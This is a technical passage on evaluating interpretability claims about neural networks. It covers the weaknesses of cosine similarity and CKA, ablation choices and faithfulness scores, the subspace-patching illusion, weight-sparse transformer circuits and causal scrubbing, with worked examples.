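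Subtracting the average is well justified here because it doesn't affect the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every word's unembedding weights changes every word's score by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average of a hidden activation could change the predictions, because later layers may use that average. Researchers should therefore decide whether to subtract a mean based on its role in the network, before they see which choice gives the better score.

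### Size, exponents and averages

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a matrix, but a network's behaviour may depend on it. In Wu and Cao's nearest-neighbour transformer, the attention matrix is diag(αI, 0, βI), with β close to −2α late in training. Two such matrices with β = −2α, one with α = 0.01 and the other with α = 100, have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. But the first spreads attention almost evenly over the available points, while the second finds the nearest neighbour by putting nearly all the attention on the closest point, barring near-ties.

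Fitting an exponent can raise a similarity score without improving the theory. Suppose WᵀW is diag(9, 1) and a theory predicts a power of diag(1, 9), which ranks the two inputs in the wrong order.

| Power applied to the prediction | Predicted matrix | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | diag(1, 9) | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | diag(1, 3) | 0.42 |
| 1/4 | diag(1, 1.73) | 0.59 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching diag(1, 1) | Approaching 0.78 |

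Raising a matrix to a small power shrinks the differences between its eigenvalues, so the prediction approaches the identity matrix, which resembles any matrix with a strong diagonal. This effect gave the Neural Feature Ansatz counterexample of Tansley and colleagues a cosine similarity of nearly 1. Choosing the power before measuring similarity avoids the problem. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which tests the ansatz on networks that learn modular arithmetic, takes a power of 1/2 from earlier results.

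Averaging can cancel errors. Suppose a theory predicts the weights (1, 0) for each attention head in a layer, and the layer's two heads have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their average is (1, 0), which matches the prediction perfectly, although each head has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the prediction. Im and colleagues also averaged attention over heads when they compared their theory with Pythia, so the match they found is with the layer's average, and the theory may not describe any individual head.

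Averaging the scores themselves is safer but can still hide a failure. If eleven layers have a cosine of 1 and a twelfth has a cosine of 0.1, the average is 0.925. In a network where every input passes through all twelve layers, one badly predicted layer may ruin the output.

### How high unrelated matrices score

People often compare a cosine with zero, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For vectors of d independent random numbers with mean zero, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.25 in 16 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) makes this comparison and finds that activations in real transformers have average cosines far above what such random vectors would produce. A 3,000-by-3,000 matrix has nine million entries, so by this standard even a cosine of 0.01 is about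 30 standard deviations from zero.

Cosine similarity can mislead when two matrices share a trivial structure. If every entry of both matrices is an independent random number between 0 and 1, their cosine is about 0.75 because none of the entries are negative. Tables of attention weights or word frequencies also have no negative entries, so their cosine can be high for the same reason.

A less obvious case is WᵀW, the matrix in the ansatz. Let W have h rows and d columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is a sum of h squares, so it is close to h, while the other entries average zero. Any two such matrices therefore both resemble a multiple of the identity. Their expected inner product is h²d and their expected squared length is hd(h + d + 1), which makes their typical cosine about

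h / (h + d + 1)

For 128 rows and 768 columns, the formula gives 0.143. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports an average cosine of 0.1427 in a simulation of 1,000 pairs of random attention-head matrices. For a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, a common design in transformers, the formula gives 0.8 for two unrelated matrices. Subtracting the average entry, as Pearson correlation does, barely lowers the score when d is large, because the shared structure lies on the diagonal.

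Computing the same score for an untrained network can show how much of it comes from such structure. In one of Tansley and colleagues' examples, the two sides of the ansatz had a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 after.

The choice of random comparison can determine the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* measures how far the six leading directions of a model's word geometry overlap with those of models from other families. The overlap was 0.698, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.025, which makes the shared structure look enormous. A stricter comparison, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomized only its direction, gave 0.636, leaving only about 9% of the original overlap to be explained.

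### Centered kernel alignment

Most comparisons between networks use activations, because the networks' weights have different shapes or no natural correspondence. The best-known score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for this purpose. The usual linear version has three steps.

1. Run both networks on the same n inputs. Record the activations of one layer from each network as matrices X and Y, with a row for each input, and subtract the average of each column.
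2. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each entry is the inner product of a network's activations for a pair of inputs, so the tables record which inputs the network represents as similar.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two tables, which equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare layers of different widths, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change its result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, then used CKA to match each layer with its counterpart in another network. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of canonical correlation, an older family of statistics.

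Because CKA is a cosine, the directions in which activations vary most dominate the score, even if later layers barely use them. The score also doesn't depend on the readout. In the XOR example, the difference network and the sum network have identical outputs but a CKA of 0.2 over the four inputs. Flipping the sign of the difference network's readout makes every answer wrong, but the resulting network still has a CKA of 1 with the original.

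Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, point out another problem with applying CKA directly to weights. It gives the same score to any two orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect. For such a matrix X, XXᵀ is the identity, so without centering, CKA gives a perfect score of 1 when comparing a quarter turn with no turn at all. Min and Wang instead match each column of one matrix with the column of the other that has the largest absolute cosine, and summarize the distribution of these best matches. Their score separates distant layers of the language model Llama 3.1 more clearly than CKA does, but that is not by itself evidence that it is more accurate. It also ignores signs, so it can't distinguish a matrix from its negative.

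### Wide layers and the best of many comparisons

CKA can be high for unrelated activations when a layer has many more dimensions than there are test inputs. The formula for random matrices applies again, with the layer's width in place of h and the number of inputs in place of d. For independent random activations with 8,192 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, it gives a CKA of about 0.89. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions, which lowers CKA, but comparisons between narrow and wide models remain biased.

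This bias affected a prominent 2024 claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. The usual method compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reports the highest score. Deeper models have more layer pairs to compare, so their highest score tends to be larger by chance alone.

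Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between images and texts many times and recomputing the highest score each time. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size.

Measures of whether two networks agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability. Chance agreement on these measures is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the layer's width. So more capable models do seem to agree more about which inputs are close to each other, but the earlier CKA results were poor evidence that they agree about the whole geometry.

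### Moving the score while keeping the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can change drastically when the network's outputs barely change. They proved that moving a subset of the activations far enough in any one direction drives the CKA between the old and new activations towards a limit that is usually small. A single distant outlier is enough, because it accounts for almost all the variation and the score then reflects little else.

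Moving activations in some direction need not change the network's output, because the next layer may not depend on that direction. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a network that classifies small photographs and moved all the activations for one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. The CKA similarity between the original and moved sets of activations fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of each set correctly.

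They then changed a trained network rather than a copy of its activations. They computed the CKA between every pair of its layers, chose a different pattern of scores as a target, and retrained the network to approach the target while keeping its old outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the pattern of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

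In the network with artificially similar layers, training had pushed part of one class far from everything else, much as the theorem suggests, although nobody had specified that method.

Similar accuracy does not prove that the outputs were identical, although the retraining penalized differences from the original outputs. A bigger objection is that ordinary training does not push CKA scores toward a picture of a goblin. Davari and colleagues accept that these transformations may never arise in many applications, and they don't recommend abandoning CKA. But they also cite earlier work that traced a widely reported pattern in the CKA scores of large networks to a few dominant data points, so outliers do distort the score even when no one is manipulating it.

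Irrelevant noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two sets of activations that are identical except that one contains a lot of noise. It shows that if the activations occupy k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA is at most on the order of √(k/P), which is about 0.03 for ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently.

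### When the same function allows different activations

Braun and colleagues' elephant example shows how freely the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can vary. But they also found two groups of optimal solutions in which the training data completely determine the table of similarities between inputs. One group minimizes the sum of squared weights, and the other minimizes the sum of squared activations and squared readout weights. The two groups' tables generally differ, so comparing a network from one group with a network from the other gives an imperfect similarity score even if both compute the same function.

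Separately trained networks often resemble each other, even though most solutions are free to differ. Robustness to noise in the weights forces similar activations, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The activations multiply any noise in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any noise in the incoming weights, so the least sensitive solution keeps both the activations and the readout weights small. Similar activations may therefore reflect a shared bias toward robust or small weights as well as a shared function.

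This freedom also exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units and the max step to read handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks remove much of this freedom. Suppose the activations of two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers. Each hidden unit with a max step bends the function at the point where it switches on. If the two networks' units bent it in different places, no linear map could match their activations at the next layer, so the units themselves have to correspond. Under some further conditions, they prove that the matching fraction is at least m/d, where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of such bends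 a network of that design needs for the task.

The theorem is compatible with the elephants because a linear network has no bends, and a wide network may have many more units than it needs. If a task needs 50 bends and the layer has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees a match for only 5% of them. The more spare capacity a network has, the less the theorem limits its activations.

### Benchmarks of the scores

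A benchmark for similarity measures needs pairs of networks whose true similarity is known independently of those measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) introduced six such tests and applied them to 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' accuracy or individual outputs. The others use networks that should differ by construction, for example because some were trained on random labels or could rely on an artificial shortcut.

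No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Its results for three of the networks show how little a general ranking guarantees:

| Test of CKA | Graph network | Language network (BERT) | Image network (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with similarity in outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
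| Separating networks by reliance on a shortcut (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The shortcut test is the most relevant to safety, because a model that relies on a shortcut can behave well until the shortcut stops working. For BERT, the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64.

*From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests a family of newer measures on ReSi and another benchmark, GRS, and still describes performance as very dependent on the task. These benchmarks also compare one network with another, so a measure that ranks networks well might still be a poor test of whether a theory explains any of them.

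### What the scores are good for

Similarity scores work best for comparisons in which the sources of error stay fixed, such as finding corresponding layers in two networks of the same design. Following one network over training is also suitable, because its layer widths and the test inputs don't change. Scores can also help researchers choose which pairs of models to study, even if they don't explain the models' behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds consistent trends between the CKA of pairs of models and how the models behave when they interact, under all four versions of CKA it tries.

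A low cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights is often more informative than a high one. If the comparison has already removed the parameter symmetries, a low score shows that the theory is wrong about most of the weights, though it may still be right about the output, as with diag(0, 1).

A high cosine can support a claim about outputs only if the remaining error is small compared with the weakest signal that matters. At the best rescaling k, the error ‖W − kP‖ equals √(1 − c²)·‖W‖, where c is the cosine, and no single entry of W − kP can be larger than that. In the diagonal example, the output depends on one weight of size 1 in a matrix of length 10.05. At a cosine of 0.995, the error in that weight can be as large as 1, so the prediction can miss it entirely. Guaranteeing that the prediction is within 10% of that weight requires a cosine of 0.99995.

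## Removing parts of the network: ablation

Ablation is a more direct test of whether the unmatched part of the weights affects the output, which a similarity score can't show. Researchers remove a part of the network, or replace its activation with an uninformative value, and measure how the output changes. Im and colleagues ablated weights by removing their theory's predicted component from each matrix. Most researchers ablate activations instead, because a part can influence later layers only through its activation.

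### Removing the circuit or removing the rest

If a circuit is necessary for a task, ablating it should make the network fail, and if it is sufficient, ablating everything else should leave performance intact.

A circuit can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. In the XOR difference network, the first hidden unit is necessary because the network gets (−1, +1) wrong without it, but it isn't sufficient because it gets (+1, −1) wrong on its own. If a network contained two complete copies of a circuit and used whichever gave the larger output, each copy would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. The whole network always passes both tests, so a pass is informative only when the circuit is much smaller than the network.

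Researchers can also run the network on an altered input with a different right answer, copy in the circuit's activations from the original input, and check whether the original answer returns. This isolates the circuit less well because the restored signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

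Passing either test shows which parts matter but not what they compute. The score depends on which parts researchers remove and what values they substitute, not on the algorithm they have in mind. For example, the sum and larger-of-two accounts of the difference network involve the same two hidden units, so they get the same score from every ablation. Researchers have used ablations to support incompatible accounts of networks trained on permutation groups.

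### What to put in place of an activation

There are four common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation copies the activation from another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the original ones. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed this method and find the constant by gradient descent.

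Zero ablation removes everything the part contributes, including any constant that later layers rely on. Mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is a sentence that ends just before a name, the average activation can still encode that a name comes next, whereas an average over ordinary web text would mostly lose this information.

The table shows what happens when we ablate the first hidden unit of the difference network, using the four XOR inputs.

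| Ablation | Replacement value | Average squared change in output | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.375 | 75% |
| Resampling | 0 with probability ¾, 1.41 with probability ¼ | 0.75 | 69% on average |
| Optimal (for squared change) | 0.35 | 0.375 | 75% |

The output is a linear function of this unit, so the mean is the best constant and resampling causes twice the squared error of mean ablation. When the function is nonlinear, resampling can cause less error than mean ablation. Suppose a part's activation is +1 or −1 equally often, and the next layer outputs its square. The output is always 1, so the part carries no useful information. But zero and mean ablation both set the activation to 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes the part look essential. Resampling and optimal ablation leave the output at 1.

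Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the network needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the part's importance, because spoofing is a side effect of the method.

Optimal ablation does the least damage of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input. The average loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under fixed ones, and the best constant, which optimal ablation uses, does at least as well as that average. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

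Li and Janson measured the size of the spoofing effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They ablated the attention heads and the layers of hidden units one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. This means that most of the damage measured by the usual methods on this task came from spoofing.

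Optimal ablation is less conservative as a test of sufficiency. Ablating everything outside a circuit requires fitting a constant for every removed part, and the fitting may help the circuit pass.

### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually report sufficiency as a percentage called faithfulness, although it measures only behaviour. For the indirect-object task, the formula is

faithfulness = 100% × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

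M_right and M_wrong are the full network's scores for the right and wrong names, and F_right and F_wrong are the same scores after ablating everything outside the circuit. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 15 | 11 | 4 | 100% |
| Circuit A | 13 | 10 | 3 | 75% |
| Circuit B | 16 | 10 | 6 | 150% |
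| Circuit C | 10 | 11 | −1 | −25% |

Circuit B favors the right answer more strongly than the full network does, so it must be missing something that makes the right answer less likely. GPT-2 does contain attention heads that have this effect on the right name. As a description of the network, circuit B is as inaccurate as a circuit that scores 50%.

An average score can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the full network's differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's difference is 3 on both. Dividing the circuit's average of 3 by the network's average of 3.5 gives 86%, but the scores on the separate prompts are 50% and 300%, which average 175%.

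### One circuit, many scores

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues identified by hand for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name and send a signal that keeps later heads, called name movers, from attending to it. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for this circuit.

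Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different choices of method.

| Change to the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% on average |
| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Falls, though the fall is statistically significant only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those the circuit specifies | Falls |
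| Compute the mean activations from more prompts | Rises |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Rises substantially |

Prompts in which the repeated name comes first also scored higher than those in which it comes second.

The result for connections is the most damaging to the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the heads inside it, including some that they said play no part. The 87% is therefore the score of a larger circuit, and the one they described scores much further from 100%.

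Scores also varied widely between prompts. Few were close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%, according to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post by the same team. The most extreme scores are weak evidence about the circuit, because the formula divides by the full network's difference, which is close to zero when the network rates the two names about equally likely. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

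Replacement activations can push a network towards a wrong answer, as happened in tests of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything was ablated, mean ablation left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling gave 0%, because each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The isolated circuit also scored 0% under resampling, although it had done well under mean ablation. That score doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and ablating the circuit destroyed performance under both methods.

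Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs rather than trained. One transformer computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling copies the same positions back in, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against an answer key based on zero ablation, and all three had looked imperfect. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the algorithms and the answer key, all three found the right circuit.

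A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which ablation method produced it, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different methods. Some choices of method follow from the claim, so someone who describes a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. Whether to use mean or resampling ablation is often less clear, and anyone whose account passes under only one of them needs to justify that choice.

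Even with a fixed method, a circuit with a good average score can still fail badly on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model disagree most. They found that the indirect-object circuit behaves differently from GPT-2 even on ordinary prompts from its own task. They point out that if the failures were concentrated in sentences about romantic objects, for instance, these might be too rare to lower the average much.

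*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that small changes in the data or settings can make circuit discovery algorithms return very different circuits. This instability is one reason to use statistical tests such as those in *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs*.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can miss an important part if another part takes over its function. McGrath and colleagues found components in large language models that are dormant in normal use but become active after ablation of an earlier component. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has similar backup heads, which behave somewhat like its name-mover heads.

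Suppose a network scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one, and its main head supplies 3 of those points. A backup head contributes nothing while the main head works, but supplies 2.5 points when the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head alone lowers the gap only from 4 to 3.5, and ablating the backup alone changes nothing. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, but ablating both lowers the gap to 1.

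Testing parts together solves this problem only for small groups. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs but about 10⁴³ subsets.

The sufficiency test doesn't find backups either. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes the backup, but the main head still works, so the score doesn't change. An account that leaves out the backup can therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about what happens when the main head fails.

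### The subspace illusion

Many researchers now intervene on a single direction within a layer's activations, because one piece of information may be spread over many hidden units. They replace the activation's component along that direction with its value on another input, and leave the rest unchanged. They often find the direction by training it so that this replacement changes the output in the desired way.

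Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching activations along a direction can change the output as intended even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output equals x and comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always zero and the first has no effect on the output.

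We then copy the value along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

1. The original activations are (1, 0, 1), and those in the other run are (5, 0, 5).
2. Along the chosen direction, their values are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding this difference along the direction adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

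The intervention makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 5, without changing the unit that carries the input. The first unit's value differs between the two runs, and the intervention uses that difference to switch on the second unit, which is otherwise inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched a layer of hidden units outside the indirect-object circuit for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Copying the direction's value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But this layer has 3,072 hidden units and passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions can't affect the output. When they removed the part of their direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they copied the activations of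 the whole layer, the preference rose by 8%.

The results were very different in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, which every later layer takes as input. There, the trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion would also reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the readout ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that intervening with this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than 5.

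That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues copy the value along the line the vector spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to length 1 and gives an output of 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5, because the readout responds to only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. The GPT-2 layer passes on 768 numbers, so the test can separate directions there.

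Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 experiment failed to find anything, since the intervention changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They note that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a small effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 reduces the log-odds by about 50%. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would lower that to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

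Their broader objection is to the word "illusion", because the layer might contain two representations of name order that normally cancel, and the intervention would then reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. That is good evidence that such a direction can exist without the network having learned it. The intervention still changes the output, so the direction may be useful for controlling the model, but the layer as a whole does not seem to pass on name order in normal use. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the intervention, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

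### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to isolate. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

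They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep, where a node is a single hidden unit or a similarly small part. It froze every other node at its mean activation over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

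At any loss, the circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

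The model still did each task when Gao and colleagues set everything outside that task's circuit to its mean, and it did badly when they ablated only the circuit. They supported their claim that a unit distinguishes single from double quotes with other evidence, from its activations, its connections and separate interventions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to train frontier models this way.

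They chose mean ablation as a compromise between an easier test and a stricter one. The easier test copied activations between paired prompts, but it missed anything the two prompts shared. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the test missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. The stricter test, causal scrubbing, would replace the value of each node outside the circuit with any value that node takes on real data, and it was much harder for their early circuits to pass. They argue that mean ablation is still reasonable, since unusual activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it.

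A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives reason to doubt that argument when an algorithm has searched for the circuit. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it found a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which the model continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can apparently create a behaviour by choosing which parts to remove.

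In another test, the right continuation was "him" or "her", whichever matched the first of two names. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave it a probability near zero in these sentences, so those circuits had passed the ablation test using a rule that the model didn't use.

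The replication used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits, but its author thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, so the results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. But a search over thousands of nodes can find a set whose removal has effects that happen to cancel out, whichever constant replaces the removed nodes. One commenter on the post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't pass by relying on one particular combination of removed nodes.

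## Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Ablation can't test a claim about what a part of a network computes, but researchers can test one by replacing the part's activation with its activation on another input for which it should compute the same result if the claim is true. If a hidden unit only registers whether a number is greater than 3, for instance, its activation for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8.

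*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, turned this idea into an algorithm that makes all such replacements at once and gives the whole account a single score.

### The algorithm

The researcher first writes the account as a formal hypothesis, which has three components:

- A graph of the network, with a node for each part and arrows showing which parts feed into which.
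- A smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, in which each node computes a simple feature of the input.
- A mapping that pairs each node of the algorithm with a node of the network. It specifies only which nodes correspond, not which activation stands for which value.

The test then runs as follows.

1. Pick a reference input at random and note its right answer.
2. Start at the network's output. For each part feeding into it that the hypothesis includes, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on the feature that the part should compute.
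3. For the parts feeding into it that the hypothesis leaves out, pick one input completely at random and use their activations on it.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its part, and repeat the process for whatever feeds into that part, back to the start of the network.
5. Run the network on this mixture of activations and measure the loss against the right answer from step 1.

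The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference inputs. A single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs, and the reference input need not be one of them. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements preserve the information that matters, so the loss should stay the same.

### A false account that fails

In the XOR difference network, the first hidden unit is active only on (−1, +1) and the second only on (+1, −1). Suppose someone proposes instead that the first unit indicates whether x₂ is +1, the second indicates whether x₁ is +1, and the network outputs 1 when exactly one of these is true. This account gives the right output on all four inputs and involves the same two units as the correct account, so ablating the units can't show which account is correct.

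Causal scrubbing can. For the reference input (+1, +1), the first unit's replacement only has to have x₂ = +1, so it is either (−1, +1), which gives an activation of 1.41, or (+1, +1), which gives 0. The second unit's replacement only has to have x₁ = +1, so its activation is also 1.41 or 0, independently of the first. The network gives the right answer, 0, only if both activations are 0.

| Reference input | Right answer | First unit | Second unit | Chance of a right answer |
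|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1.41 | 50% |
| (−1, +1) | 1 | 0 or 1.41 | 0 | 50% |
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 0 or 1.41 | 0 or 1.41 | 25% |

Average accuracy falls from 100% to 56%. If we convert outputs to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the average loss rises from 0.401 to 0.781.

Researchers usually report the result as loss recovered:

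loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

The baseline represents knowing nothing about how the network works. One choice is to shuffle the network's outputs among the inputs, which gives a loss of 0.754 here. The false account therefore recovers about −7%, which is worse than assuming the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. The correct account recovers 100%, because inputs that agree on whether a unit should be active always give that unit the same activation.

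### Balanced parentheses

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, applied the method to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

They already had an account of it from earlier work. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from right to left, no opening parenthesis comes before the closing one that matches it. In their account, an attention head in the first layer computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. Two later heads use this proportion to check that the counts are equal, and a third checks whether the second condition fails at any position.

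| Account | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the counts and a third checks every position | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, specifying where the first two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| As the 93% account, specifying what the third head reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
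| As above, with a corrected measure of the proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Details for all three heads, with the correction | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Baseline: outputs shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The original account assumed that the first-layer head attends only to later positions, but the score of 77% led to the discovery that it also attends somewhat to earlier ones. Adding this to the account raised the score to 84%. The score is low partly because the test is very strict here. The third head marks a string as unbalanced if any position fails, and the test draws each position's activations from a different input. If each of 40 replacements had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, there would be a 55% chance of at least one.

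The improvement from 88% to 93% came instead from plots of the heads' outputs, which had already made Chan and colleagues suspect that two of the heads checked the first parenthesis. They point out that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing, because most strings that fail the more detailed check also fail the simpler one.

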